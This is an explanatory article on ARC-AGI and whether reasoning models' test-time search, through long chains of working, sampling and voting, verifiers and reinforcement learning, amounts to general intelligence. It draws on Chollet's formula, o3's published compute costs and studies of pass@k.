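# Whether test-time search in reasoning models counts as general intelligence

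## What does it mean to test general intelligence with puzzles?

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI, is a series of puzzle benchmarks for artificial intelligence (AI). The AI researcher François Chollet published the first in 2019, and a foundation named ARC Prize now runs the series, verifies scores and holds yearly competitions. Chollet made the puzzles easy for people and hard to prepare for, so that a score would reflect how well a system handles new problems rather than how much it has already learned. AI systems did badly on them for five years. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Between 2024 and early 2026, the best commercial models' scores on the first benchmark rose from about 5% to above 90%. Researchers disagree about whether that rise shows anything like general intelligence, partly because they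 disagree about what the models do and what a puzzle can measure.

### Skill and the ability to acquire skills

A program that plays Go better than any person is skilled at Go, but it can't play a different board game until its developers retrain it. A decent human Go player will learn the new rules in an evening and play badly but sensibly. *ARC-AGI Series*, ARC Prize's introduction to its benchmarks, argues that a developer with unlimited training data, or unlimited freedom to build knowledge into a system, can achieve any level of skill, so the score doesn't show how well the system generalises by itself.

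Psychologists make a related distinction in human intelligence, between crystallised and fluid intelligence, which Raymond Cattell introduced in the 1940s. Scherrer, Breit and Preckel (2024) note in *Crystallized Intelligence, Fluid Intelligence, and Need for Cognition* that the definitions have hardly changed since. Crystallised intelligence is the ability to understand and use knowledge gained from experience and schooling. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems by deliberate effort when earlier knowledge cannot resolve them. Examiners usually test crystallised intelligence with factual questions, and fluid intelligence with figure puzzles such as Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern.

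John Horn, who developed the theory of fluid and crystallized intelligence with Cattell, gave an example of a problem that can be solved with either. A hospital has 100 patients. An even number of them have one leg and wear one shoe, and half of the rest go barefoot. How many shoes are being worn? Someone who knows school algebra can solve this with an equation. A child who has never learned algebra might notice that as many patients go barefoot as wear two shoes, so the average is one shoe per patient, or 100 in total.

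Fluid and crystallised intelligence are hard to separate in people. Cattell's investment theory holds that people use fluid intelligence to learn, which builds crystallised intelligence, and *Fluid Intelligence and Competence Development in Secondary Schooling* cites large studies that link fluid intelligence to how much students learn. But when Scherrer and colleagues tested 341 German students twice, a year apart, fluid intelligence at the start did not significantly predict growth in crystallised intelligence. The two do correlate in people, along with most other mental abilities, which is why an examiner can learn something about a person's general abilities from a short matrix test. We can't assume the same correlation in a machine whose makers chose what to train it on.

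### Chollet's definition and its formula

Chollet's 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency, meaning how much new skill it gains over some range of tasks, relative to the knowledge it started with and the experience it used. ARC Prize similarly defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that learns as efficiently as humans do. Many other definitions are based on economically useful work.

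The paper also gives the definition as a formula. Chollet's notation hangs extra labels for the system and the skill level on nearly every term. Without them it reads:

$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T \, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C \, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \right]$$

- $I$ is the intelligence of the system over a chosen scope, meaning a set of tasks. "Avg" is the average over every task $T$ in that set.
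- $\theta_T$ (theta) is the level of skill the system has to reach on the task, for instance 80% of answers correct.
- $\omega_T$ (omega) is a weight that puts scores from different tasks on one scale and lets the person measuring count some tasks as more valuable than others.
- $C$ is a curriculum, the sequence of examples and feedback that the system goes through while it learns. The sum runs over every curriculum that brings the system up to $\theta_T$, and $p_C$ is the probability of each.
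- $GD_{T,C}$ is generalisation difficulty, a number from 0 to 1. It is the share of a solution to the test that someone would still lack after finding the simplest program that fits the training examples.
- $P_T$ stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contained before it began to learn.
- $E_{T,C}$ stands for experience, the relevant information in the training data that was new to the system when it arrived, again as a share of the solution.

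Chollet measures generalisation difficulty, priors and experience all using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that does a given job. Suppose the shortest program that solves a task well enough is 100 bits long. If a system's built-in knowledge would save 20 of those bits, its priors have a value of 0.2.

A toy calculation shows how systems with equal scores can differ in intelligence. The 100-bit task has a weight of 1 and a target of 80%, and each system has a single curriculum with a probability of 1. System A starts with 20 bits of the solution and gets the other 80 from training. System B starts with 50 bits but learns less efficiently, and needs the same material repeated until its training has supplied 150 bits. The test differs from the training by the same amount for both systems, a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. In a third case, System A's developer trains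 it on near-copies of the test, which lowers the generalisation difficulty to 0.05.

| Case | Score | Priors | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Intelligence on this task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.40 |
| System B | 80% | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 / 2.0 = 0.20 |
| System A, trained on near-copies | 80% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 × 0.05 / 1.0 = 0.04 |

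All three would look identical on a leaderboard, but by Chollet's measure System A is twice as intelligent as System B, and the near-copies remove most of the evidence its 80% would otherwise have provided.

The formula counts only information, not computing time. The 2019 paper mentions computing time, energy and risk as things that another measure of efficiency might count. If two systems begin with the same knowledge and see the same examples, the formula doesn't penalize one for trying a million candidate rules on a puzzle when the other tries three.

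ARC Prize has since begun to measure efficiency in other ways. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet required every reported result to include its computing cost. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces an interactive benchmark that counts a model's moves in a game but not its internal reasoning. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues take the strictest view in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the puzzles. They interpret the benchmark's principles to mean that a system that reaches high accuracy only at massive computing expense has not shown human-like intelligence. That may be a reasonable rule, but it is an addition to the 2019 formula.

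### What a puzzle looks like

Chollet uses the puzzles as a practical substitute for his calculation, which no one can run on a real model. No general procedure finds the shortest program for a task, and nobody has an inventory of what a large model contains.

*ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), a report on that year's competition, describes the format of ARC-AGI-1, the original benchmark. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which a hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The test-taker then gets a new input and has two attempts to produce its output. Grids can be up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The rule differs from task to task, so working out one gives little help with the next. Only an exact match counts, so an answer with a single wrong cell earns no credit.

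People see these grids as pictures. Underneath, as ARC Prize explains, each task is a list of whole numbers, one per cell, and it is usually in this form that a language model receives it. Here is a small invented task written that way, with 0 as the background and every other number as a colour:

```
Example 1     Example 2     Example 3     Test

1 0 2         0 0 1         0 4 4         7 7 7
1 0 2         0 0 0         0 0 4         0 0 0
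1 0 0         2 2 0         3 0 0         0 8 8

becomes       becomes       becomes       becomes

1 0 0         0 0 0         0 4 4         ? ? ?
1 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 4         ? ? ?
1 0 0         2 2 0         0 0 0         ? ? ?
```

Many rules fit Example 1 alone, such as erasing colour 2, keeping only the left-hand column, or keeping the bigger shape. Example 2 rules out the first two, because colour 2 survives and part of it lies outside the left-hand column. But keeping the shape that touches the bottom edge also fits both examples. Example 3 rules that out, because the 3 touches the bottom edge and vanishes. The rule is therefore to keep the largest shape and erase the rest, and the answer is a row of 7s above two rows of 0s.

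A solver that had settled on the bottom-edge rule would have kept the 8s and scored nothing. The rule "keep the most common colour, ignoring the background" would have produced the right grid and earned full marks, since the benchmark checks only the grid, not the rule used to produce it.

The task takes very little knowledge. The solver needs to see that neighbouring cells of one colour make up an object, and that three is more than two. Developmental psychologists, most notably Elizabeth Spelke, call such notions core knowledge. It covers simple counting, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals. Children typically have it before the age of four. ARC Prize restricts its puzzles to core knowledge for two reasons. First, a test that used English would penalise any person or machine that had not learned English, however intelligent they were. Second,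 when everyone starts with the same small stock of knowledge, differences in score are more likely to come from how well they use it.

The design tries to hold the formula's difficult terms constant. It limits priors to core knowledge and experience to a handful of examples, and it keeps generalisation difficulty high by using a new rule for each task. If these controls work, the raw score is a fair stand-in for efficiency.

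It holds fairly well for people. Chollet and colleagues report that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original secret tasks and together solved all of them. Researchers at New York University gave each published evaluation task to ten paid online workers, and 99% of the tasks were solved by at least one worker. That standard is more generous than the average worker's score, which Vahdati and colleagues put at 77%.

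A machine's developer controls its priors. ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks. Of these, 400 are public training tasks that show the format and let a system learn the core knowledge it will need, and another 400 are public tasks on which researchers can check their own progress. ARC Prize keeps 100 fully secret for competitions and reserves the last 100, the semi-private set, for testing commercial models, which requires sending the questions to the model makers' servers. Secrecy stops developers from training on the answers, but they can still train on a great many puzzles of the same general kind, and every such puzzle adds to the priors that the score is supposed to hold fixed.

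*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of AGI, objects that Chollet's approach risks tying general intelligence so closely to one class of abstract puzzle that the benchmark measures aptitude for that class. Chollet's formula allows this because it averages over whatever scope of tasks someone picks, and grids of coloured cells are a narrow scope.

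### Language models, reasoning models and test-time compute

A language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. It answers questions by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use does not change them. A model asked to solve a puzzle without working through it first starts writing the digits of the output grid immediately, and it uses about as much computation per digit on a hard puzzle as on an easy one.

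A reasoning model is a language model trained further, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out long working before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a scoring procedure rewards the good attempts, and training makes similar attempts more likely. In its working, which can run to many thousands of tokens, the model may propose a rule, check it against a second example, find that it fails and propose another.

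Test-time compute is the computing a model uses to answer a question, as opposed to the computing used to train it. Letting the model work longer uses more of it, as does asking the same question many times and choosing among the answers. *ARC-AGI-3* uses this distinction to describe two periods of AI development. From 2019 to 2024, most developers sought better performance by increasing training data and training compute. In 2022, researchers found that simply prompting a model to write out its steps improved its reasoning. This gave developers a second way to improve performance, through test-time compute, and led to the reasoning models.

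### Why scores near zero mattered

Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reproduces a list of early ARC-AGI-1 scores from Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 2% in 2023, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. These low scores were striking at the time because the same models could write essays and pass professional exams. Today's leading models all score far higher.

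Chollet took the models' failures on these puzzles as evidence that they could not adapt at all. In the ARC Prize post of December 2024, he described a language model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. A prompt calls up the program that matches it best, and the model runs that program on the input. He called this "memorize, fetch, apply". Such a system can reach any level of skill at tasks its training covered, but when no stored program fits, it cannot build one. Building one takes a stock of reusable parts and the ability to combine them into something new on the spot. The models plainly had the parts, since the puzzles need nothing beyond what small children know, so Chollet concluded that the models could not combine them.

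The history of scaling strengthened the argument. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers made their language models more than 10,000 times larger between 2020 and early 2024. Over the same period, the best ARC-AGI-1 score by any method rose only to about 34%. If the models had lacked only knowledge, that much growth should have helped much more.

One weakness in the argument is that a language model reads the grid as a string of digits, where shapes that are easy to see in a picture are much harder to make out, so some of the failures may have been failures to see the objects at all. This cannot be the whole explanation, because reasoning models later did well on grids in the same text form. A bigger weakness is that the 5% score came from asking GPT-4o for a single direct answer. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the same model write thousands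 of short Python programs for each puzzle, ran them, and kept those that reproduced the examples. Chollet and colleagues report that this raised the score to 42%. GPT-4o's weights evidently held much of what the puzzles required, even though direct answers did not bring it out. One can read this as support for Chollet, since something outside the model had to do the combining and checking, or as a sign that the low scores reflected how people were using the models more than what the models could do.

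Scores rose quickly with reasoning models. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the semi-private tasks in December 2024 at its most expensive setting, and by early 2026, according to Vahdati and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96%. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that, as of March 2026, the newest language models that don't reason at length before answering still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. This suggests that the gains came from what reasoning models do at test time, and that newer training data alone would not have produced them.

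A low score may count against general intelligence, but a high score is not enough to establish it. Chollet held that o3 had really adapted to new tasks but was not AGI, since it still failed some puzzles that people find very easy. The ARC Prize post calls the benchmark a research tool and "not an acid test for AGI", and proposes a harder standard, under which AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI.

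The dispute is over what the high scores show. Sceptics argue that they measure computing power and preparation. In their view, a model that can generate and check enough candidate answers, using rules and procedures taken from human examples, will eventually find the right grid without the ability that lets a person grasp a new rule from three examples. Their opponents answer that solving an unfamiliar problem consists of proposing rules, testing them and discarding the failures, for people as much as for machines. Some add that the newest models have moved beyond this kind of search.

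## What do reasoning models do with extra computing at answer time, and is it search?

People on both sides of the dispute say reasoning models use test-time compute to search, but "search" can refer to very different procedures. Strictly, test-time search means producing several candidate solutions to one problem, comparing them and revising them. Some uses of test-time compute involve all of this, but one popular use involves very little of it.

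### One long chain of working

The simplest way for a model to use extra compute is to write a longer text. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so a failed attempt can influence the next one. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The task was to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain objects. The model set up an equation, got a negative number of residents, wrote that there must be an error and started again. Its second attempt ended with the false equation 900 = 1,924. It then tried another approach and reached the correct answer, 73.

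This is small-scale search, because the model tried several candidates, producing a new one each time the last one failed. A chain of reasoning that goes straight from question to answer involves no search, however long it is.

Longer chains don't always contain more candidates. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without showing it examples of human reasoning. Its chains came to include trial and error, self-checks and parallel approaches. But in experiments on a smaller model, answers kept getting longer even on easy questions that the model already got right. Raising the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average answer length but barely improved the results.

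### Many samples and a vote

Language models pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different working each time. A developer can use this by drawing many independent samples. If each sample has a probability $p$ of being right, the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Here $1-p$ is the chance that one sample fails, and $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all $k$ samples fail. Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the $k$ samples succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single try.

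| Chance that one sample is right | 6 samples | 100 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 9.5% | 64.1% |

With enough samples, then, a model that is nearly always wrong will almost certainly produce a right answer, but that answer still has to be picked out from the wrong ones. The usual method is to submit the most common answer, which fails when a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. Suppose that 1% of a model's samples contain the correct grid, 20% contain one particular wrong grid, and the rest are scattered over many others. Out of 1,024 samples, about 10 will be correct and about 205 will contain that same wrong grid. The wrong grid will be submitted, and drawing more samples makes this more certain. ARC-AGI allows a second attempt, but this helps only if the correct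 grid is the second most common.

*Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves more generally that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a vote settles at a limit that depends only on how often the model gives each answer. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured the gap on mathematics problems with Llama-3-8B, now several generations old. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They tried three ways of picking an answer, all based on votes or on scores from a second model, and the biggest improvement over that range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

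Voting can remove bad luck in sampling. If the correct grid is the model's most common answer at 30%, six samples may easily miss it or produce a tie, while a thousand will almost always put it first. This is closer to an opinion poll than to search, because no sample draws on another and the procedure never tests an answer against the problem.

### Samples checked by a verifier

A verifier checks whether a candidate answer is right before the system submits it. Software tests and proof-checking programs are examples. With a perfect verifier, one correct sample is enough to solve a problem, so the system can use all the coverage in the table above. Brown and colleagues had an open coding model try to repair real software and used automatic tests to identify the successful repairs. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each.

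Sampling many answers and checking them with a verifier is a crude kind of search, because a failed attempt doesn't influence later ones. Verifiers also make mistakes. For 11.3% of the software problems, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code. And sampling can't find a solution that the model practically never writes. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples per problem from the Pythia models, an older family trained less on code, and the models solved none of a set of programming contest problems.

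Each ARC-AGI puzzle includes example pairs of input and output grids, which can partly verify a solution. Ryan Greenblatt used them to filter programs written by GPT-4o, though a program that reproduces every example may still contain the wrong rule. If the model writes the output grid directly, there is no program to test on the examples, so choosing between grids requires a vote or an evaluation by a second model.

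### Tree search

In tree search, the system checks its work partway through an attempt. It writes several possible first steps, scores them, extends the most promising and drops the rest, and it can return to an earlier branch if a later one scores poorly. On a grid puzzle, one branch might assume that the rule concerns size and another that it concerns colour. Game programs made the method famous. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, looked ahead through huge numbers of positions and scored them with a formula written by people. AlphaGo used trained neural networks to decide which branches to explore.

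Tree search is search in the full sense because it compares unfinished candidates to decide where to use the remaining compute. This requires a way to judge unfinished work, and for reasoning in words, that is much harder to build than a test of a finished answer.

### The o3 preview of December 2024

OpenAI's o3 preview was the first reasoning model to score well on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize published how much compute the model used. At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize tested it with 6 samples per task and again with 1,024. The costs below use ARC Prize's December 2025 revision, which prices the model at $80 per million tokens. The two middle rows come from dividing the total tokens by the 100 semi-private tasks and by the number of samples.

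| Semi-private set, 100 tasks | 6 samples | 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | about 56,000 | about 56,000 |
| Total cost | $2,680 | $456,000 |
| Cost per task | $26 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

The samples were equally long in both runs, so the extra compute was used for more samples rather than longer thinking. On the 400 public tasks, the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5% even though samples in the larger run were shorter, at about 23,000 tokens compared with 46,000 in the smaller run.

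The score rose by 11.8 points between 6 and 1,024 samples, or about 1.6 points for each of roughly 7.4 doublings. At that rate, the last doubling, from 512 to 1,024 samples, would have added one or two puzzles for about $228,000. Two measurements can't show whether the gains came evenly or mostly near the start, but the model already solved three-quarters of the puzzles with six samples. ARC Prize notes that a person would do the work for about $5 per task. Its public leaderboard had a $10,000 limit, which only the smaller run met, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still shows only systems that cost less than that to run.

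The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing in her newsletter aiguide, understood OpenAI to have chosen o3's final answers in the larger run by a vote among 1,024 samples (*Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, 2024). If she is right, the correct grid had to be one of the model's most common answers, and a grid that appeared only ten times would have lost. So on the puzzles it solved, o3 tended to get the rule right more often than it made any particular mistake. That is evidence against the view that o3 generated guesses until one fit, at least across samples. Any real search must have taken place within individual samples, which at 56,000 tokens each were easily long enough for it.

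Mitchell first called the larger run "brute force". She then preferred "heuristic search", because a trained network generates the candidates and never produces most of the conceivable ones.

### Chollet's account of the mechanism

Chollet believed that o3's core mechanism was "natural language program search and execution within token space". In his view, a chain of working is a program written in ordinary language, which the model then carries out. He thought o3 explored many possible chains, perhaps with something like the tree search that game programs use, while a second model judged which were promising. The language model's training would guide the search. On this account, o3 could build new programs, an ability Chollet had found missing in GPT-4o.

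He also saw two weaknesses. Another model has to judge a plan written in English, and its judgement may fail on unfamiliar problems, whereas a computer can test a Python program by running it on the examples. He also thought the system relied on worked examples that human experts had written and labelled, so it could not learn to search by itself as a game program can.

Chollet said in the same post that all this was speculation, and one piece of his evidence is weak. He argued that a single task could use tens of millions of tokens because the search had to explore so many paths, including dead ends. Repeated sampling is a simpler explanation for the published figures, since 1,024 separate samples of 56,000 tokens each come to 57 million. The smaller run used 335,000 tokens per task and still scored 75.7%.

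Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI quoted on aiguide, thought the talk of tree search was misguided. He said o1 and o3 could be "just the forward passes from one language model", meaning the model writes one token after another with no separate machinery to guide it. OpenAI has disclosed little that would settle the question. A commenter on Mitchell's post says, second-hand, that the company describes o3 as just a model, perhaps with minor software around it to count votes.

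Open models make Lambert's version plausible. Yue and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1 as the first model with downloadable weights to match or surpass o1, o3's predecessor. R1 writes its reasoning as a single text. Tang and colleagues' model learned to backtrack and check itself without any human reasoning to copy. A model can therefore learn to search within one chain of reasoning without a tree, a second model to judge the branches, or the expert examples that Chollet thought necessary. It is not known whether the o3 preview had any of these.

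### The o3 that OpenAI released

The version of o3 released to the public in April 2025 did much worse. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of grid puzzles from March 2025, the model scored under 3% at both settings. At high effort, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but they were probably the easier ones, and ARC Prize kept the result off its leaderboard.

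OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the preview. It had less test-time compute, was tuned for chat and other products, and, unlike the preview, had not been trained directly on ARC tasks. With so many changes at once, we can't tell from the drop how much of the preview's score came from its thousand samples. The 87.5% score applied to one expensive configuration of the preview, not to the "o3" that people used in 2025.

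The released model tended to use more tokens on its wrong answers than on its right ones, and it was more often correct on tasks it finished sooner. The model takes longer on hard puzzles and fails them more often, so this pattern would appear even if extra thinking helped. On tasks the model solved at both the medium and high settings, ARC Prize found that the high setting consistently used more tokens to reach the same answer.

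### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If o3 was a single model writing a single text, then its skill at working through puzzles came from training, and the question about search becomes a question about training. Rewarding a model's successful attempts might teach it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Or it might only make the model produce on the first try solutions that it would otherwise have produced once in a few hundred samples, in which case the search was done during training.

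Researchers can use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to tell the difference. They compare the trained model with its base model, the version from before reinforcement learning, over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves Problem A in 30% of samples and Problem B in 1%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. Average accuracy on one try rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 256 samples per problem, though, the base model's expected pass@k is about 96%, because it will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B. The trained model's is 50%, because it never solves B.

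Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of open models, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 10.2% of a set of hard mathematics problems on one try and 69.1% within 256 tries. After 450 steps of reinforcement learning, it solved 28.3% and 63.9%. Another trained model, given many tries, solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its base model solved those 19 and four others. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, although that test covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, produced no fundamentally new reasoning. Training a small model on a stronger model's written reasoning did increase the range of problems it could solve.

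Their own results are a little less uniform than this. They compared six training methods on the same problems at an earlier stage, and three matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 samples.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that pass@k counts lucky answers as successes. Given a thousand tries at a problem with a whole-number answer, a base model will sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning. They had another language model check the working, and counted a sample only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model beat the base model on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 at every number of samples up to 1,024. The lead was less clear on two easier sets, and training did not improve results on a fifth set, which includes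 many physics problems.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and checked some of the working by hand. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for five of the six hardest AIME problems that they could judge. But the solution they print as correct for the puzzle about the town's residents supports Wen and colleagues. Its last equation uses 1,924 instead of 2,024 and 805 instead of 905, and it reaches the correct answer, 73, only because the two errors happen to cancel.

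*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) also criticizes the statistics. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, for good evidence of both a lead over the base model at small k and a deficit at large k. Only one narrowly passed, and it failed once Yang corrected for the number of tests. One problem is that base models ramble and hit the length limit more often, which counts as a failure, so the choice of limit can create or hide a crossover. The effect is still real in some cases. With a generous limit and 1,060 fresh problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model at large k, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no reliable loss.

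Yang also found where the losses came from. On average, reinforcement learning improved results on hard problems. But on 2% to 3% of the problems that the base model could sometimes solve, the trained model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. In one case, a base model had solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

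This loss of coverage looks more like a flaw in how the models were trained than an unavoidable effect of training, and other researchers have reduced it. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, kept the model close to its original behaviour on problems it rarely solved, and improved both single-try accuracy and coverage. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised coverage at 256 samples above the base model's. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that gains on the first try reduce coverage later, but it assumes that training only shifts probability among a fixed set of strategies, which excludes the possibility of a new one.

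Much of the gain from standard training is probably sharpening, which means making good existing answers more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model whose single-try accuracy rose 2.1 points while its coverage at 64 samples fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) matched the single-try accuracy of reinforcement learning by strengthening a model's existing tendencies, without an answer key. But applying both methods to one model worked better than either alone, so reinforcement learning must have contributed something the other method did not. In Tang and colleagues' trillion-parameter model, coverage at 1,024 samples rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-try accuracy kept climbing. They take this to mean that the model first discovers new approaches and then sharpens them.

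The clearest cases of new ability come from tasks where the base model fails completely. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model on mazes shown as pictures. The base model solved none of the mazes that needed five or more steps, even with 1,024 samples, and training extended its reach from two steps to about six. *AuXSpec* (2026) tested models on writing formal descriptions of what programs should do. Within 256 samples, the trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model could not, and failed on only one that the starting model could solve.

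*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most controlled test. Sun and colleagues took the mechanics of an old computer game about sorting robots and invented a programming notation for it that no model could have seen. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there were no successes to reward. Sun and colleagues began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model still solved under 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, eventually reaching 100%.

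Zero successes in 12,800 attempts shows that the base model's average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000, but doesn't prove that it lacked the ability. If any chance of success counts as ability, though, the claim that the solutions were already in the base model is nearly impossible to refute, because a model that can write any text has some chance of writing the right one. Within a realistic number of attempts, the trained model can solve a puzzle that the base model can't.

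Sun and colleagues also trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, then changed the task to test how far the new ability extended. The models coped with harder versions and with combinations of features they had practised separately, though less well as the complexity grew. They did worst when the new problem needed a qualitatively different solution.

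## Does trying many combinations of known operations count as intelligence?

Weeks after OpenAI announced o3's score on ARC-AGI-1, Pfister and Jud (2025) argued in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that the score came from knowledge and computing power, not intelligence. They objected that a machine can solve the benchmark's puzzles by trying combinations of known operations until one fits. Both had ties to the benchmark. They worked at Lab42, a Swiss institute that ran the 2022 and 2023 ARC competitions with Chollet, and ARC Prize (2024) thanked them for helping to advance ARC-AGI-2.

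### Pfister and Jud's argument

Pfister and Jud start from Chollet's distinction between skills and the ability to acquire them. In their terms, a skill lets an agent achieve a specific goal under known conditions, while intelligence is the ability to create new skills for conditions the agent has not met before. An agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves its goals, the more varied the goals and worlds it can handle, and the less knowledge it needs. Knowledge here means all the information the agent has, including its existing skills. They give no formula for weighing these criteria.

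Pfister and Jud also consider whether a general problem-solver is possible. The No Free Lunch theorems, from the mathematics of optimisation, show that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Pfister and Jud answer that intelligence only has to work in worlds with some regularity. An algorithm that assumes more about those regularities does better where the assumptions hold and worse elsewhere. By that reasoning, a program designed around ARC's rules could do very well on ARC and be useless for anything else.

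Their argument about o3 runs as follows:

1. Every ARC rule is a combination of operations from a small, finite set that represents core knowledge, such as mirroring a grid or changing one colour to another.
2. Each task has exactly one right output, and the examples let a solver check a candidate rule before it submits an answer.
3. A solver can therefore do well by trying huge numbers of combinations, without first working out how to represent the problem.
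4. o3 got its score in this way, with the help of a great deal of computing power.
5. Most problems in the physical world and in human affairs come with no ready-made operations, and nobody can test solutions to them in advance.
6. So trying out predefined operations on a massive scale cannot be a basis for general intelligence, and o3's score does not show that o3 is intelligent.

The conclusion about o3 depends on how the model worked, and the conclusion about the method depends on what problems outside the benchmark are like.

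### Representing a problem and optimising within it

Someone planning a trip to a distant town must decide what makes a route good, perhaps that it saves time and money, before comparing routes. Pfister and Jud call the first step "exploration" and the second "exploitation". They think exploration is usually much harder because it means finding out which aspects of a situation matter and how they relate. They say ARC's designers have already done the exploration by defining every solver's task as finding the simplest combination of core-knowledge operations that turns each input into its output.

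Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, illustrates the difference with a classic puzzle. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, cover the remaining 62 squares? A computer could try one arrangement after another, though even a full board can be covered in over 12 million ways. But every domino covers one dark and one light square, and opposite corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. Anyone who notices this can also answer immediately for a larger board, while the trial-and-error program has to start again.

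Roitblat thinks AI has succeeded only at well-structured problems, which have a known set of states, a known set of moves and a clear test for success. In his view, people supply that structure, the training data, the network's design and the prompt, and the machine only adjusts its parameters. This account omits what a reasoning model does to solve a particular puzzle, since the model's parameters stay fixed while it answers.

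### What blind enumeration can do

The purest version of the method Pfister and Jud describe uses a domain-specific language (DSL), a small programming language whose operations suit one kind of task. A DSL for ARC might have operations that rotate a grid, find its objects, pick the largest object or erase a colour. If a puzzle's rule is to keep only the largest object, three operations in sequence solve it: find the objects, pick the largest, and draw it on an empty grid.

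A blind enumerator runs every possible chain on the examples and keeps the ones that reproduce every example. With $b$ operations, there are $b^n$ chains of length $n$. The table is calculated for 100 operations and a computer that tests a million chains a second.

| Operations in the chain | Number of chains | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10^6$ | 1 second |
| 4 | $10^8$ | under 2 minutes |
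| 5 | $10^{10}$ | under 3 hours |
| 6 | $10^{12}$ | 12 days |
| 8 | $10^{16}$ | over 300 years |
| 10 | $10^{20}$ | about 3 million years |

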